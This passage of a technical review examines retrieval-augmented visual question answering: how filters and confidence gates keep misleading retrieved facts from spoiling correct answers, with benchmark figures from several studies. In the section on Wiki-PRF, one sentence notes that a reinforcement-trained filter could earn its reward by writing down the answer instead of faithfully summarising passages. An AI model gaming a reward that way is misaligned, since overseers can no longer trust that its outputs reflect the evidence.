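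All of these were single-hop questions, so they don't show whether extra facts do more harm when a question takes several steps. M³-VQA offers some evidence, because it also tested models with the full Wikipedia section around each supporting sentence. The longer text lowered average accuracy across seven models from 49.9% to 45.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 4.8 points on one-hop questions, 7.7 on two-hop, 7.4 on three-hop and 3.7 on those with four or more. But the 7-billion-parameter version lost the most, 14.2 points, on one-hop questions. The harm from surrounding text therefore didn't consistently grow with the number of hops.

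Researchers could use the umbrella picture for a more direct test. They could ask both "What is an umbrella used for?" and "What is the thing the man is holding used for?", always supply the triples needed, and add the same number of distractors each time. In one condition, the distractors would be about things unrelated to the picture. In the other, they would give the uses of other objects in it, such as the bicycle. If confusable facts are a particular problem for multi-step questions, the triples about other objects in the picture should lower accuracy more on the two-hop question than on the one-hop question, while the unrelated triples should affect both about equally.

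## How are misleading facts filtered out before the model sees them?

Filters remove some of the retrieved facts before the model sees them, which usually raises average accuracy. In one test, a small model's accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 18.3% to 10.1% when it received every passage from twenty retrieved articles, but rose to 27.0% when it received only the passages that a filter had kept. Filters also discard some facts that the model needs. Studies that propose filters report average scores, so they don't show how often filtering prevents retrieved facts from turning a correct answer into a wrong one.

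### Scoring each triple against the question

The simplest filter scores each triple by its similarity to the question and keeps those that reach a threshold, as Jhalani and colleagues did for OFA. Suppose the question is "What is the thing the man is holding used for?" and the system has ten triples, with these invented scores:

| Triple | Score | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| (man, holds, umbrella) | 0.84 | yes |
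| (hand, used for, holding) | 0.77 | no |
| (bicycle, used for, riding) | 0.71 | no |
| (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain) | 0.66 | yes |
| (man, wears, coat) | 0.58 | no |
| (man, is a, human) | 0.49 | no |
| (bicycle, left of, man) | 0.45 | no |
| (umbrella, related to, rain) | 0.38 | no |
| (bicycle, has, two wheels) | 0.27 | no |
| (bicycle, slower than, car) | 0.15 | no |

A loose threshold of 0.4 keeps seven triples: the two needed ones and five distractors. A strict threshold of 0.7 keeps only three, but loses the fact about umbrellas and lets through the ones about hands and bicycles. A model that relied on those three might answer "riding". The best choice here is about 0.6, which keeps both needed triples and two distractors. No threshold keeps only the needed triples, because the question doesn't name the umbrella and so matches the fact about bicycles at least as well as the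 one about umbrellas.

How much each mistake matters depends on how well the model can answer without the facts. A current vision-language model can recognize the umbrella and has learned what umbrellas are for, so removing every fact would do little harm. If the question is when a church was built, the model probably can't answer correctly once the filter removes the fact that gives the date.

Strict thresholds may have worked best for Akasaka and Han because their commonsense statements couldn't show where an object was, so strict filtering removed little useful evidence. Looser thresholds have worked better when the retrieved text contains the answer.

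### Training a model to filter passages

In *ReAG*, Compagnoni, Morini and colleagues (2025) replaced the similarity score with a small vision-language model. Given the image, the question and one passage, the model estimates the probability that the passage would help. They trained it on a million examples in which 70% of the irrelevant passages closely resembled relevant ones, so it had to learn more than whether a passage matched the general topic.

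They then gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B three different inputs, without training it on the task:

| Passages supplied | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| All, from the twenty best-matching articles | 19.2% | 10.1% |
| Only those the filter kept | 38.0% | 27.0% |

The unfiltered passages lowered accuracy on both datasets. On InfoSeek, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, so at least 45% of the answers that were right without passages became wrong. On Encyclopedic-VQA, at least 12% of such answers became wrong. With the filter, the same search became useful on both datasets.

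Compagnoni and colleagues also measured the filter's mistakes on Encyclopedic-VQA, which few studies do. The filter kept 94.6% of the passages that contained the evidence and removed 95.7% of the irrelevant ones, reducing the average number of passages from 128.6 to 5.7. Most of the passages that reach the model are probably still irrelevant, because the 4.3% that the filter fails to remove is five or six of about 128 irrelevant passages.

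Filtering is also more likely to remove needed evidence when a question requires several passages. If the losses are independent, the filter keeps both passages for a two-hop question 89% of the time and all four for a four-hop question 80% of the time.

Accuracy was highest when the filter kept every passage with at least a 10% chance of being relevant, and lower at the usual cutoff of 50%. So in this system, losing a useful passage hurt accuracy more than keeping a doubtful one.

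Another approach trains the filter on whether the final answer is right. *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Wiki-PRF, that trains a model called VLM-PRF this way. VLM-PRF first chooses image tools to improve the search, such as one that crops the picture to the object in question. It then reads the retrieved sections and writes a short text with the information it selects as relevant. A separate model, which the method does not train, answers from that text.

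VLM-PRF was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training favors those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. On 2,000 InfoSeek questions, the system scored 40.2% before training, 41.8% when the filter learned by imitating examples, and 46.3% with reinforcement learning.

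Filtering itself added less than this. In a test of the 3-billion-parameter VLM-PRF on 10,000 InfoSeek questions, adding the filter to the image tools raised accuracy from 36.76% to 39.48%. Filtering took 3.4 of the 6.2 seconds the system needed for each question.

Hong and colleagues compared the system with ordinary retrieval as the encyclopedia grew, always making sure that it contained the right article. With 10,000 articles, the smaller version scored 53.0% against 49.7% for ordinary retrieval. With 50,000, it scored 43.7% against 32.1%. The advantage grew because a larger encyclopedia contains more articles that the search can mistake for the right one. These gains include the effect of the image tools, so filtering accounts for only part of them. (With 100,000 articles, the paper gives ordinary retrieval the same scores as no retrieval, 21.4% and 23.7% for the two model sizes. It gives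 ordinary retrieval a much higher score, 34.22%, in the test on 10,000 questions, so one set of figures may be mislabeled.)

A filter that rewrites passages can make mistakes that a keep-or-remove filter can't. It may drop the one date the question asks for, or copy it wrongly, and the answering model has no access to the original passage. The reward also doesn't require the rewritten text to be faithful to the passages, so a filter that can produce the answer without them can earn the reward by writing that answer down.

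Hong and colleagues don't report how often the filter drops needed information. The 7-billion-parameter system scored 65.8% on InfoSeek when given the right article. Some of the remaining errors may come from evidence lost in the rewriting, but others will come from the answering model or from InfoSeek's faulty reference answers.

### Keeping what is visible or audible

A filter can also check the facts against the image. A triple about a car is a natural one to remove if the picture contains no car. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *M3KG-RAG*, built such a filter for questions about video and sound. It works in three steps:

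1. A program called GroundingDINO searches four frames of the video for the subject and the object of each triple. The filter takes the highest confidence for each and adds the two numbers.
2. Another program scores how well the triple, written as a sentence, matches the sound. The filter adds this to the visual score and removes the triple if the total is below a threshold.
3. A language model reads the question and the surviving triples, and removes those that are clearly irrelevant, contradictory or repeated. Its instructions are to keep a triple when it is uncertain.

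They tested the steps with Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video and sound, on questions from the VALOR dataset. Another language model graded each answer against a reference, and the scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Filter | Score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.91 | 4.30 |
| Visual check | 41.35 | 5.75 |
| Sound check | 41.70 | 4.48 |
| Both checks | 42.96 | 6.02 |
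| Both checks, then the language model | 44.87 | 7.02 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the full system's score as 44.67.)

The same model scored 32.42 with no facts. The unfiltered triples therefore added 8.49 points, and the filter added another 3.96. Unlike the passages in Compagnoni and colleagues' test, these triples helped before filtering, probably because they came from captions of clips that looked or sounded similar. When the researchers instead used a similarity search to find facts in Wikidata, the score fell to 30.28, below the score without facts.

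A filter can't supply facts that the search missed. Park and colleagues also tried a search that compared the clip directly with the text of the triples instead of with other clips. With that search, filtering raised the score only from 36.62 to 36.96, so nearly all of its benefit disappeared.

The gain may also be smaller for other models. The researchers tested the filter by itself only on Qwen2.5-Omni. On VALOR, the full system beat the same group's earlier system, VAT-KG, by 9.23 points with Qwen2.5-Omni, but by only 0.95 with VideoLLaMA2 and 0.67 with GPT-4o.

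The researchers varied the threshold for the combined visual and sound score and found little difference in performance between 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2. Performance dropped noticeably at 1.5 and 1.8, which they attribute to the removal of useful triples. They don't count those triples, but judging by the scoring rule, triples with one invisible end are probably at risk. GroundingDINO's confidence can't exceed 1, so such a triple gets a visual score of at most 1. For questions about video alone, they set the threshold at 1.5, which would remove (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain) on a dry day because the picture shows an umbrella but no rain. The rule suits triples that describe a scene, but it can remove the outside facts that retrieval is meant to supply.

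A system can use the vision-language model itself to identify the triples in an image, instead of using separate programs. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) tested this on Winoground, where the task is to match captions to images. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog".

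A program turns each caption into triples, so the triples contain no outside knowledge and may be false for the image. In the first turn, the model lists the triples it can see in the image, and in the second it uses only those to judge whether the caption fits. An item counts toward the group score only if the model matches both captions to the right images and both images to the right captions.

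These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The text score requires the right caption for both images, and the image score requires the right image for both captions.

| Triples supplied | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |
| All | 74.5% | 73.5% | 64.2% |
| Only those the model selected | 76.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% |

These group scores correspond to about 251, 257 and 264 items. Filtering gained only seven items over supplying every triple, and Bhattacharya doesn't report how many items improved and how many got worse. If nine improved and two got worse, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time.

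The extra turn may also have helped by itself, because it makes the model examine the image before judging the caption. Lai and Huang found that most of the benefit of their two-step method came from using two steps, even when the misleading text was visible throughout. Bhattacharya attributes the gain mainly to removing irrelevant triples. A two-turn run that kept every triple would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

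The paper gives no filtered score for LLaVA-1.5, the model that most needed a filter. LLaVA-1.5's group score fell from 27.5% to 20.3% when the model received all the triples, so at least 26% of the items it had matched correctly became wrong. Filtering might not have restored those items, because a model with weaker vision may also be worse at selecting the visible triples.

A visibility check can also remove the best evidence that a caption is false. If the caption says a dog is chasing a cat but the picture shows a cat chasing a dog, the model should discard (dog, chases, cat). It then has to treat the absence of triples from the caption as a sign of a mismatch. Both turns are part of one conversation, so the model can still refer to the triples it discarded.

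For questions that need outside knowledge, this filter has the same weakness as the video threshold. It would keep (man, holds, umbrella), but nothing in how it works would make it keep a fact about what an umbrella is used for.

### Keeping facts that lead to the answer

Suppose someone asks what could keep the man in the picture dry. A filter that compares the scene graph with the words of the question might remove the umbrella, since the question doesn't mention one.

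KG-ViP, from Li and colleagues, finds the question's main terms in the knowledge graph, collects the facts around them, and keeps the most closely connected ones. A vision-language model then uses those facts to remove unrelated objects and relations from the image's scene graph. For example, if the question is about staying dry and the facts mention umbrellas, the model keeps an umbrella in the scene graph but can remove a bicycle.

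The system then compares the picture of each remaining object with pictures in the knowledge graph to retrieve more facts. If it removes an object too early, the object is missing from the scene graph and the system retrieves no facts for it at this step. The answering model may still recognize the object because it receives the original image.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of treating the scene graph, again with a language model grading the answers:

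| Scene graph | Everyday objects | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Not filtered | 60.04 | 30.99 |
| Filtered using the question | 59.77 | 33.39 |
| Filtered using related facts | 60.40 | 35.44 |

On the questions about films, filtering with related facts scored 2.05 points higher than filtering with the question alone. Those questions usually take several steps, so they are more likely to depend on objects and people they don't name. On the questions about everyday objects, which mostly take one step, all three scores were within 0.63 points of each other. Filtering with the question alone scored lowest there, although it did better than no filtering on METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the reference answer.

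The film test also favors a method that uses the knowledge graph. A model wrote the questions from film stills, scene descriptions and facts from the researchers' own graph, and was told to ask about things the picture alone couldn't fully answer. People's questions may be less closely connected to whatever graph is available.

The filter could also remove objects needed to answer the question, because its published prompt includes the related facts and the scene graph but not the question itself. Suppose the question is "What is the thing the man is holding used for?" and the man is holding an umbrella. The facts related to "man" may not mention umbrellas, so the filter could remove the umbrella. The paper doesn't report how often the filter removes needed objects.

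Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, go further and select facts that together produce an answer. Their study uses only text. For each question, the system predicts which relations connect the thing named in the question to the answer, follows them through the knowledge graph, and keeps the facts along the way. In the umbrella example, it would follow "holds" from the man to the umbrella and "used for" from the umbrella to keeping off rain. It would keep both triples even if they barely resembled the question.

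The system learns these chains of relations from training questions labeled with the correct chain. For a new question on WebQSP, a dataset of questions people wrote as web searches, it finds the ten most similar training questions and chooses a chain by vote, giving closer matches more weight. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", the chosen chain leads from Lenin to a marriage record and then to Nadezhda Krupskaya.

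This table gives average results for seven open language models on WebQSP. A question can have several answers, so the table shows how often a model gave exactly the right set and how often it gave at least one right answer.

| Facts supplied | Exactly right | At least one right | Tokens in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question, same number as the selected set | 21.6% | 46.9% | 424 |
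| 100 facts ranked by a trained search program | 43.9% | 78.6% | 2,139 |
| Set selected by following relations | 54.1% | 77.0% | 414 |
| Correct chain, supplied by annotators | 64.6% | 87.1% | 425 |

The selected set contained 14.7 facts on average. Models did far worse with the same number of facts chosen by similarity, so the advantage came from the choice of facts, not just from a shorter prompt. With the selected set, models gave exactly right answers more often than with the 100 ranked facts, but gave at least one right answer slightly less often. The larger set more often contained every correct answer, though the models didn't always find them all.

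Stronger models may benefit less from a small set of selected facts. On ComplexWebQuestions, a harder dataset, the seven open models scored about the same with the selected facts (27.3%) as with the 100 ranked ones (27.0%), while stronger language models scored 3.5 to 7.6 points higher with the 100. Selecting fewer facts risks losing evidence, and that risk is less worthwhile when a model can already ignore distractors.

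Facts count as "sufficient" here if they produce an answer, even a wrong one. On WebQSP, a check confirmed that the facts produced an answer along the predicted chain for 45.6% of questions, but the answer was exactly right for only 78.7% of those questions. If the system follows the wrong relation, the facts it selects can all be true and still support a wrong answer.

A small set also loses facts that could expose an error. If a graph falsely lists one person as another's parent, a separate fact that the two are sisters reveals the contradiction. Jwa and colleagues found that only 2.6% of their selected sets on WebQSP contained at least one fact with a second route between the same two things, compared with 92.7% of the sets of 100 facts. When they altered a fact in the graph before selection, the system answered 43.1% of the affected questions wrongly without detecting the error.

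### Do filters prevent harmful flips?

A filter can raise accuracy even if retrieved facts still turn just as many correct answers wrong, because the whole gain may come from correcting more wrong answers. This is a particular risk on Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, where most answers are wrong before retrieval.

In Compagnoni and colleagues' results, accuracy on InfoSeek with the filter was 27.0%, which is consistent with any harm rate from zero to 100%. The filter probably prevented many of the flips from correct to wrong answers that the unfiltered passages caused, but the scores alone can't prove that it prevented any.

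OK-VQA would be a better benchmark for measuring this harm, because models answer most of its questions correctly without retrieval. Wiki-PRF raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on OK-VQA from 72.4% to 77.8%. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, the harm rate (the share of initially correct answers that became wrong) was somewhere between zero and 31%.

The other studies have the same gap. Park and colleagues and Li and colleagues report average grades from a language model, so an answer can also become partly better or worse. Jwa and colleagues' questions leave few right answers to protect. When a needed fact was missing on WebQSP, the open models answered correctly from their own knowledge at most 4.7% of the time.

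Counting the flips would require only a no-knowledge run and a filtered run on the same questions. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) made this comparison for captions added to visual questions. Harmful flips were concentrated among answers the model had given with high confidence from the image alone, while corrections occurred at low confidence. If the same holds for retrieved facts, the model's confidence from the image alone is a useful warning sign, and a filter that uses only the question and the facts misses it.

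The most direct evidence is still Jung and Wang's test on satellite images, in which shortening the paragraphs cut EarthDial's harm rate by about half but SkySenseGPT's by only about a fifth. The program that shortened the paragraphs used only text, so it could not check which one matched the picture.

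## When should a system withhold retrieved facts altogether?

A system should withhold retrieved facts when the model is already so likely to be right that the facts would spoil more answers than they correct. The harm and repair rates determine that threshold. Estimating how likely the model is to be right on a single question is the hard part. Gating, or deciding for each question whether to use retrieved facts, has prevented large losses on tasks that need only the image. On questions written to require outside knowledge, the best gates added at most 3.4 points over always using the facts, and one simple gate lowered accuracy.

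### The break-even point

Suppose a model has probability *a* of answering a question correctly without facts. By the accuracy formula, adding facts changes that probability by (1 − a)r − a·h, so it pays only when:

(1 − a)r > a·h

r > a(r + h)

a < r/(r + h)

If r is 0.30 and h is 0.10, the limit is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, facts raise that chance to 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%. If it has a 90% chance, they lower it to 0.81 + 0.03 = 84%.

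The limit varies a lot between models and tasks. Calculated from Jung and Wang's rates, it is 64% for SkySenseGPT on satellite images and 92% for DeepSeek-VL on photographs of people. SkySenseGPT started above its limit, at 69%, and lost accuracy when it received the text. DeepSeek-VL started just below its limit, at 90%, and gained slightly.

The rule assumes that r and h are known and stable for the kind of question at hand. To estimate them, engineers have to run the model with and without facts on questions with known answers. Suppose they use 400 questions and the model gets 240 right without facts. If they measure r as 0.30 and h as 0.10, sampling error alone means the true limit could be from about 0.67 to 0.83. The rates may also depend on the model's confidence. If facts spoil only 2% of its most confident right answers and r stays the same, the limit for those questions is 0.94.

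Even a perfect gate can't gain much if harmful flips are rare. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without facts, with r = 0.30 and h = 0.10, always supplying facts corrects 12 answers and spoils six, for a total of 66. A perfect gate would keep all 12 corrections and avoid all six flips, for a total of 72. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) prove in *Know Before You Fetch* that, in general, a perfect gate beats the better of "always" and "never" by the smaller of the number of flips and the number of corrections.

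They also measured how much of this a real gate achieves, using text-only trivia questions and the language model Qwen3-8B. When each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, giving the model five passages spoiled only 3.7 answers per hundred questions, so there was little for a gate to prevent. When the passages came from a Wikipedia search, they corrected 14.7 answers per hundred and spoiled 13.2. A perfect gate could therefore have gained 13.2 points, but Dong and colleagues' gate gained about five.

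### Judging whether the question needs outside knowledge

Before the model answers, a gate can use the question and the image to decide whether outside knowledge is needed. *mR2AG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early gate of this kind. Its opening example is a photograph of a Boeing 717. An ordinary model correctly answers that the aircraft has two engines, but with retrieved passages it answers four, probably because one passage mentions the four-engine DC-8. But the model does need a passage to give the date of the aircraft's first flight.

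The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to begin its output with a label meaning either "retrieval" or "no retrieval". The model answers directly after "no retrieval". If it outputs "retrieval", the system searches Wikipedia, and the model judges each paragraph before answering from it.

The training labels depended only on where each example came from. Examples from LLaVA's general visual training data were all labeled "no retrieval", while those from a new collection, built mainly from InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, were all labeled "retrieval". The model therefore learned to recognize a type of question rather than what it knows, so it may request a search for an InfoSeek question it could have answered alone.

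These are its scores on tests that mostly concern visible things or common sense:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | mR2AG |
|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 1507.9 | 1476.2 |
| MME, cognition | 355.7 | 325.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| MMBench | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.1 |

The model kept most of its ability, though it lost 8% of its score on MME's cognition questions. We can't tell how much the gate contributed, because the two models were also trained differently. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model chose each label, or how it would have scored on these tests if it had always retrieved. The model's large gains on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA probably come from judging the paragraphs, since nearly every question in those datasets needs retrieval.

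### Answering first and checking confidence

A gate can also let the model answer without facts first and add them only if the model's confidence is low. KF-VQA, described in *A Knowledge Noise Mitigation Framework for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering*, works this way. It answers with Llama 3 8B, a language model that reads descriptions of the image instead of the image itself.

KF-VQA measures confidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 has a confidence of 0.76. The system adds facts when confidence is 0.8 or lower, so it would add them here. The measure penalizes long answers. The system adds no facts for a one-token answer with a probability of 0.94, but it does for an answer with four such tokens, because the confidence is only 0.78. The system prompts the model five times, with different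 solved examples, and uses the answer with the highest probability.

The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time on OK-VQA:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 61.3% |
| Text found with long search queries | 60.4% |
| Text found with short, focused queries | 61.5% |
| The same, with redundant text removed | 62.4% |
| The same, with gating | 63.2% |

Removing redundant text is a separate step from gating. A vision-language model finds the visual details that the question depends on, and Llama 3 uses them to pick out the useful segments of the retrieved documents. This filtering added 0.9 points, and gating added another 0.8, which is about 40 of the roughly 5,000 test questions.

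Accuracy fell when the researchers raised the threshold above 0.8, which gave the model facts for more of the questions it was already confident about. This fits the idea that facts harm confident answers. But the researchers compared thresholds on the same dataset they used for their main results, so the gain from gating may be slightly exaggerated.

### Training a gate on what the model knows

Ling, An and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *MMKB-RAG*. Their gate uses the question and image to decide whether to retrieve, but they trained it on the answering model's successes and failures. They had the model answer training questions without retrieval, and labeled each question "no retrieval" if the answer was right and "retrieval" if it was wrong. (One part of the paper reverses these labels.) They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B to predict the label, and the system retrieves when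 the predicted probability of "retrieval" is above 0.5.

Whether the model answers correctly without retrieved facts is a good training target for the gate. A gate that predicted this perfectly would supply facts for all the questions the model would otherwise get wrong and no others, which is how the perfect gate in the example reaches 72.

In practice, gating alone contributed very little:

| System | Encyclopedic-VQA, no gate | With gate | InfoSeek, no gate | With gate |
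|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved documents | 29.88% | 30.01% | 23.57% | 24.57% |
| Documents filtered one by one | 34.63% | 34.66% | 33.81% | 33.81% |
| Also filtered for consistency | 35.89% | 35.91% | 36.37% | 36.37% |

The fine-tuned model scored only 23.8% and 21.6% on these datasets without retrieval, so retrieved text could turn few right answers into wrong ones. Filtering out misleading documents left even fewer of these errors for the gate to prevent. KF-VQA's gate still helped after filtering, perhaps because its model answered 61% of OK-VQA's questions correctly without retrieved text.

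A gate is more useful when only some questions need facts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*. They had Qwen-VL-7B answer each training question 30 times and used a language model to grade the answers from 1 to 5. The average grade was 1.82 on InfoSeek and 4.27 on VQAv2, whose questions are mostly about visible things. They then trained a gate to predict how much the model needs outside help with a question. The scores below also come from a language model, on a scale from 0 to 100.

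| Test | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Gate | Share retrieved with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCaps (describing pictures) | 50.13 | 30.37 | 50.13 | 0% |
| Visual7W (mostly visible things) | 54.48 | 52.04 | 54.27 | 3% |
| Dyn-VQA, English (outside knowledge) | 21.60 | 34.93 | 32.06 | 76% |
| Mixture of all the test sets | 34.44 | 38.60 | 39.93 | 49% |

The gate avoided nearly all the damage on the first two tests, but lost almost three points on Dyn-VQA by withholding facts that would have helped. On the mixture, it scored slightly higher than always retrieving while searching for only half the questions. But when Chen and colleagues scored answers by counting matching words instead, the gate scored lower than always retrieving, 30.98 to 32.39.

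The same gate, trained on Qwen-VL's answers, also worked for GPT-4o, a stronger model. On Visual7W, always retrieving lowered GPT-4o's score from 52.96 to 47.06, while using the gate kept it at 52.89.

### What the gate's two errors cost

A gate based on confidence can make two errors. It can withhold facts from a confident wrong answer, which then stays wrong, or it can add facts to an unsure right answer, which they may spoil. Here is how both could affect the 100 questions in the example, if the model is confident in 50 of its 60 right answers and 15 of its 40 wrong ones:

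| | Right without facts | Wrong without facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident, facts withheld** | 50, all stay right | 15, all stay wrong |
| **Unsure, facts added** | 10, of which 1 turns wrong | 25, of which 7.5 turn right |

The total is 50 + 9 + 7.5 = 66.5 right answers, only half an answer more than with facts for every question. The gate keeps five confident right answers from turning wrong, but it also prevents the correction of 4.5 confident wrong ones. The rule predicts this small gain because 77% of the confident answers are right, just above the 75% limit.

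Each confident wrong answer reduces the number of right answers by r on average, and each unsure right answer reduces it by h. Confident mistakes therefore do more harm where facts correct answers more often than they spoil them. Unsure right answers could still lower the score more than the example suggests, since Kim and colleagues found that triples did more damage when a model was undecided. If facts spoiled 30% of these answers instead of 10%, the gate would get 64.5 questions right. Always adding facts would spoil the same answers and get 64 right, so the gate would still be only half an answer ahead.

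Models can also be overconfident when prompted to decide whether they need to search. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Qwen-VL triggered a search on only 14% of the English Dyn-VQA questions and scored 23.51, compared with 34.93 when it always received search results.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, found that a confidence gate can be worse than always retrieving. The gate used P(true), the probability a model gives to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. The retrieved material was a screenshot of similar images found by Google. The gate scored lower than always retrieving in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by 0.3 to 12.9 points.

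On OK-VQA, Qwen2-VL scored 58.5% without the screenshots, 62.2% with them, and 53.3% with the P(true) gate. Choosing at random whether to include the screenshots for each question would have given a score between the first two. The gate must have tended to choose the wrong option, unless its prompts also differed from those in the other runs.

Du and colleagues did better with a classifier trained to predict which of the four groups a question belongs to: right with or without retrieval, wrong with or without it, corrected by it, or spoiled by it. The classifier gained 0.1 to 3.4 points over always retrieving. They also compared a cautious setting, which retrieves only if the classifier predicts a correction, with a liberal one, which retrieves unless it predicts a spoiled answer. The cautious setting did better on OK-VQA, and the liberal one did better on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA. This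 fits the break-even rule, since the models answered about half of OK-VQA's questions correctly without retrieval but less than a fifth of those in the other two datasets.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists four measures of a model's confidence that systems use to decide when to retrieve: the probabilities of the words in an answer, agreement among repeated answers, the model's internal states, and written statements of confidence in the model's output.

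Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared such measures on twelve open vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are average results for short answers:

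| Measure | Runs of the model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated as a number | 1 | 0.58 |
| Spread of word probabilities, usual settings | 1 | 0.62 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 |
| Spread of word probabilities, more random settings | 2 | 0.75 |
| Similarity in meaning of ten further answers | 11 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence was a weak signal because 80.7% of the usable ratings were the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. The low-compute measures don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, and even the best one missed many confident mistakes. If at most 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong, the models could answer 51% of the questions using that measure, compared with 78% using a perfect ranking. The average AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, so gates based on it may work better with larger models.

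Some models show almost no variation in confidence. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary visual questions. Its confidence was about 0.999 throughout, although only 55.6% of its answers were right. A gate with KF-VQA's threshold would almost never have given it any facts.

Other models are well calibrated for only some answers. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about conversations involving maps. Its average confidence was above 0.9 when it could see a map. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 to 9 points when the right answer was "yes", but 40 to 52 points when it was "no". An overall calibration score would hide this difference.

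Training models to state better-calibrated confidence may not solve the problem. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), changing parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning left its stated confidence in what it had seen nearly unchanged in about 64% to 73% of cases. After calibration training, that rose to 70% to 79%, so its confidence depended even less on its reasoning.

Whether retrieval can correct a confident mistake also depends on its cause. *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that these mistakes came mainly from seeing things that weren't there or misperceiving things that were. If a model confidently takes the SS Monterey for another ship, a gate may skip the search that would have identified it. But if the model misjudges what is to the left of the man, no fact from a knowledge graph will help.

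A model may have low confidence because the image is hard to see, not because it lacks a fact. *SEE* (2026) describes a system that answers first and stops if it is confident. Otherwise, it enlarges parts of the image, transcribes the image, and takes a weighted vote among the resulting answers. For a question about positions, re-examining the image makes more sense than adding general facts.

Confidence may also be least reliable where retrieval helps most. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-32B on text-only medical questions. On standard licensing questions, retrieval raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 74.6%, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions, retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance.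 The best confidence threshold for the specialist questions was one that always triggered retrieval.

That failure matters less if engineers know which kind of question they have. At 14.8% accuracy, the model is probably far below the break-even limit, so the system should always retrieve, without a gate. The danger is applying a threshold tuned on easy questions to hard ones. Newer models had similar trouble. The AUROC for Qwen3.7-Plus's verbally stated confidence fell from 0.87 on the licensing questions to 0.61 on the specialist ones.

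Some evidence supports confidence gates. A gate must separate answers that retrieved facts would correct from those they would make wrong. Dong and colleagues found that confidence did this with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74 when they added one passage. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* shows a similar pattern with images in its results for captions.

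### The cost of answering twice

With a confidence gate, the model must first answer every question without retrieved facts, including the questions that then go to retrieval. Let *p* be the time for this first answer, *c* the time to retrieve facts and answer with them, and *s* the share of questions for which the gate skips retrieval. The average time per question is *p* + (1 − *s*)*c*, so the gate is faster than always retrieving only if *s* is greater than *p*/*c*.

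Dong and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-8B, answering trivia questions with Wikipedia search, took 107 milliseconds to produce a first answer, 132 to retrieve and use one passage, and 201 to retrieve and use five. The gate therefore had to skip retrieval for 81% of questions to save time over always retrieving one passage, or 53% to save time over always retrieving five. The first answer takes so long because the model spends most of the time generating words rather than reading the prompt.

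In that setting the gate skipped 61% of questions and still gained 4.4 points over simple policies that took the same time. With the small pools of passages, where harmful flips were rare, it lost 3 to 6 points. Spending the extra time on more passages would have been better.

These figures are for text, and the balance may differ for images. The model also has to process the image in the first run, although a system can store that work and reuse it if the image comes first in both prompts. Searching and filtering can take much longer than in Dong and colleagues' tests. Filtering alone took 3.4 seconds per question in Hong and colleagues' system, so skipping it even occasionally could save enough time to make up for a quick first answer. The more reliable confidence measures reduce that saving, since the best one in Seifi and colleagues' comparison needed eleven runs. The classifier that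 Du and colleagues trained saves no time, because it uses the model's internal states from both runs and so can't decide until the system has retrieved the facts.

A gate like mR2AG's takes much less computation, because the model only has to produce one label before it either answers or retrieves. A system could use such a label to withhold facts on questions like "What is left of the man?" and run the confidence check, which requires answering twice, only on questions where a fact might help.
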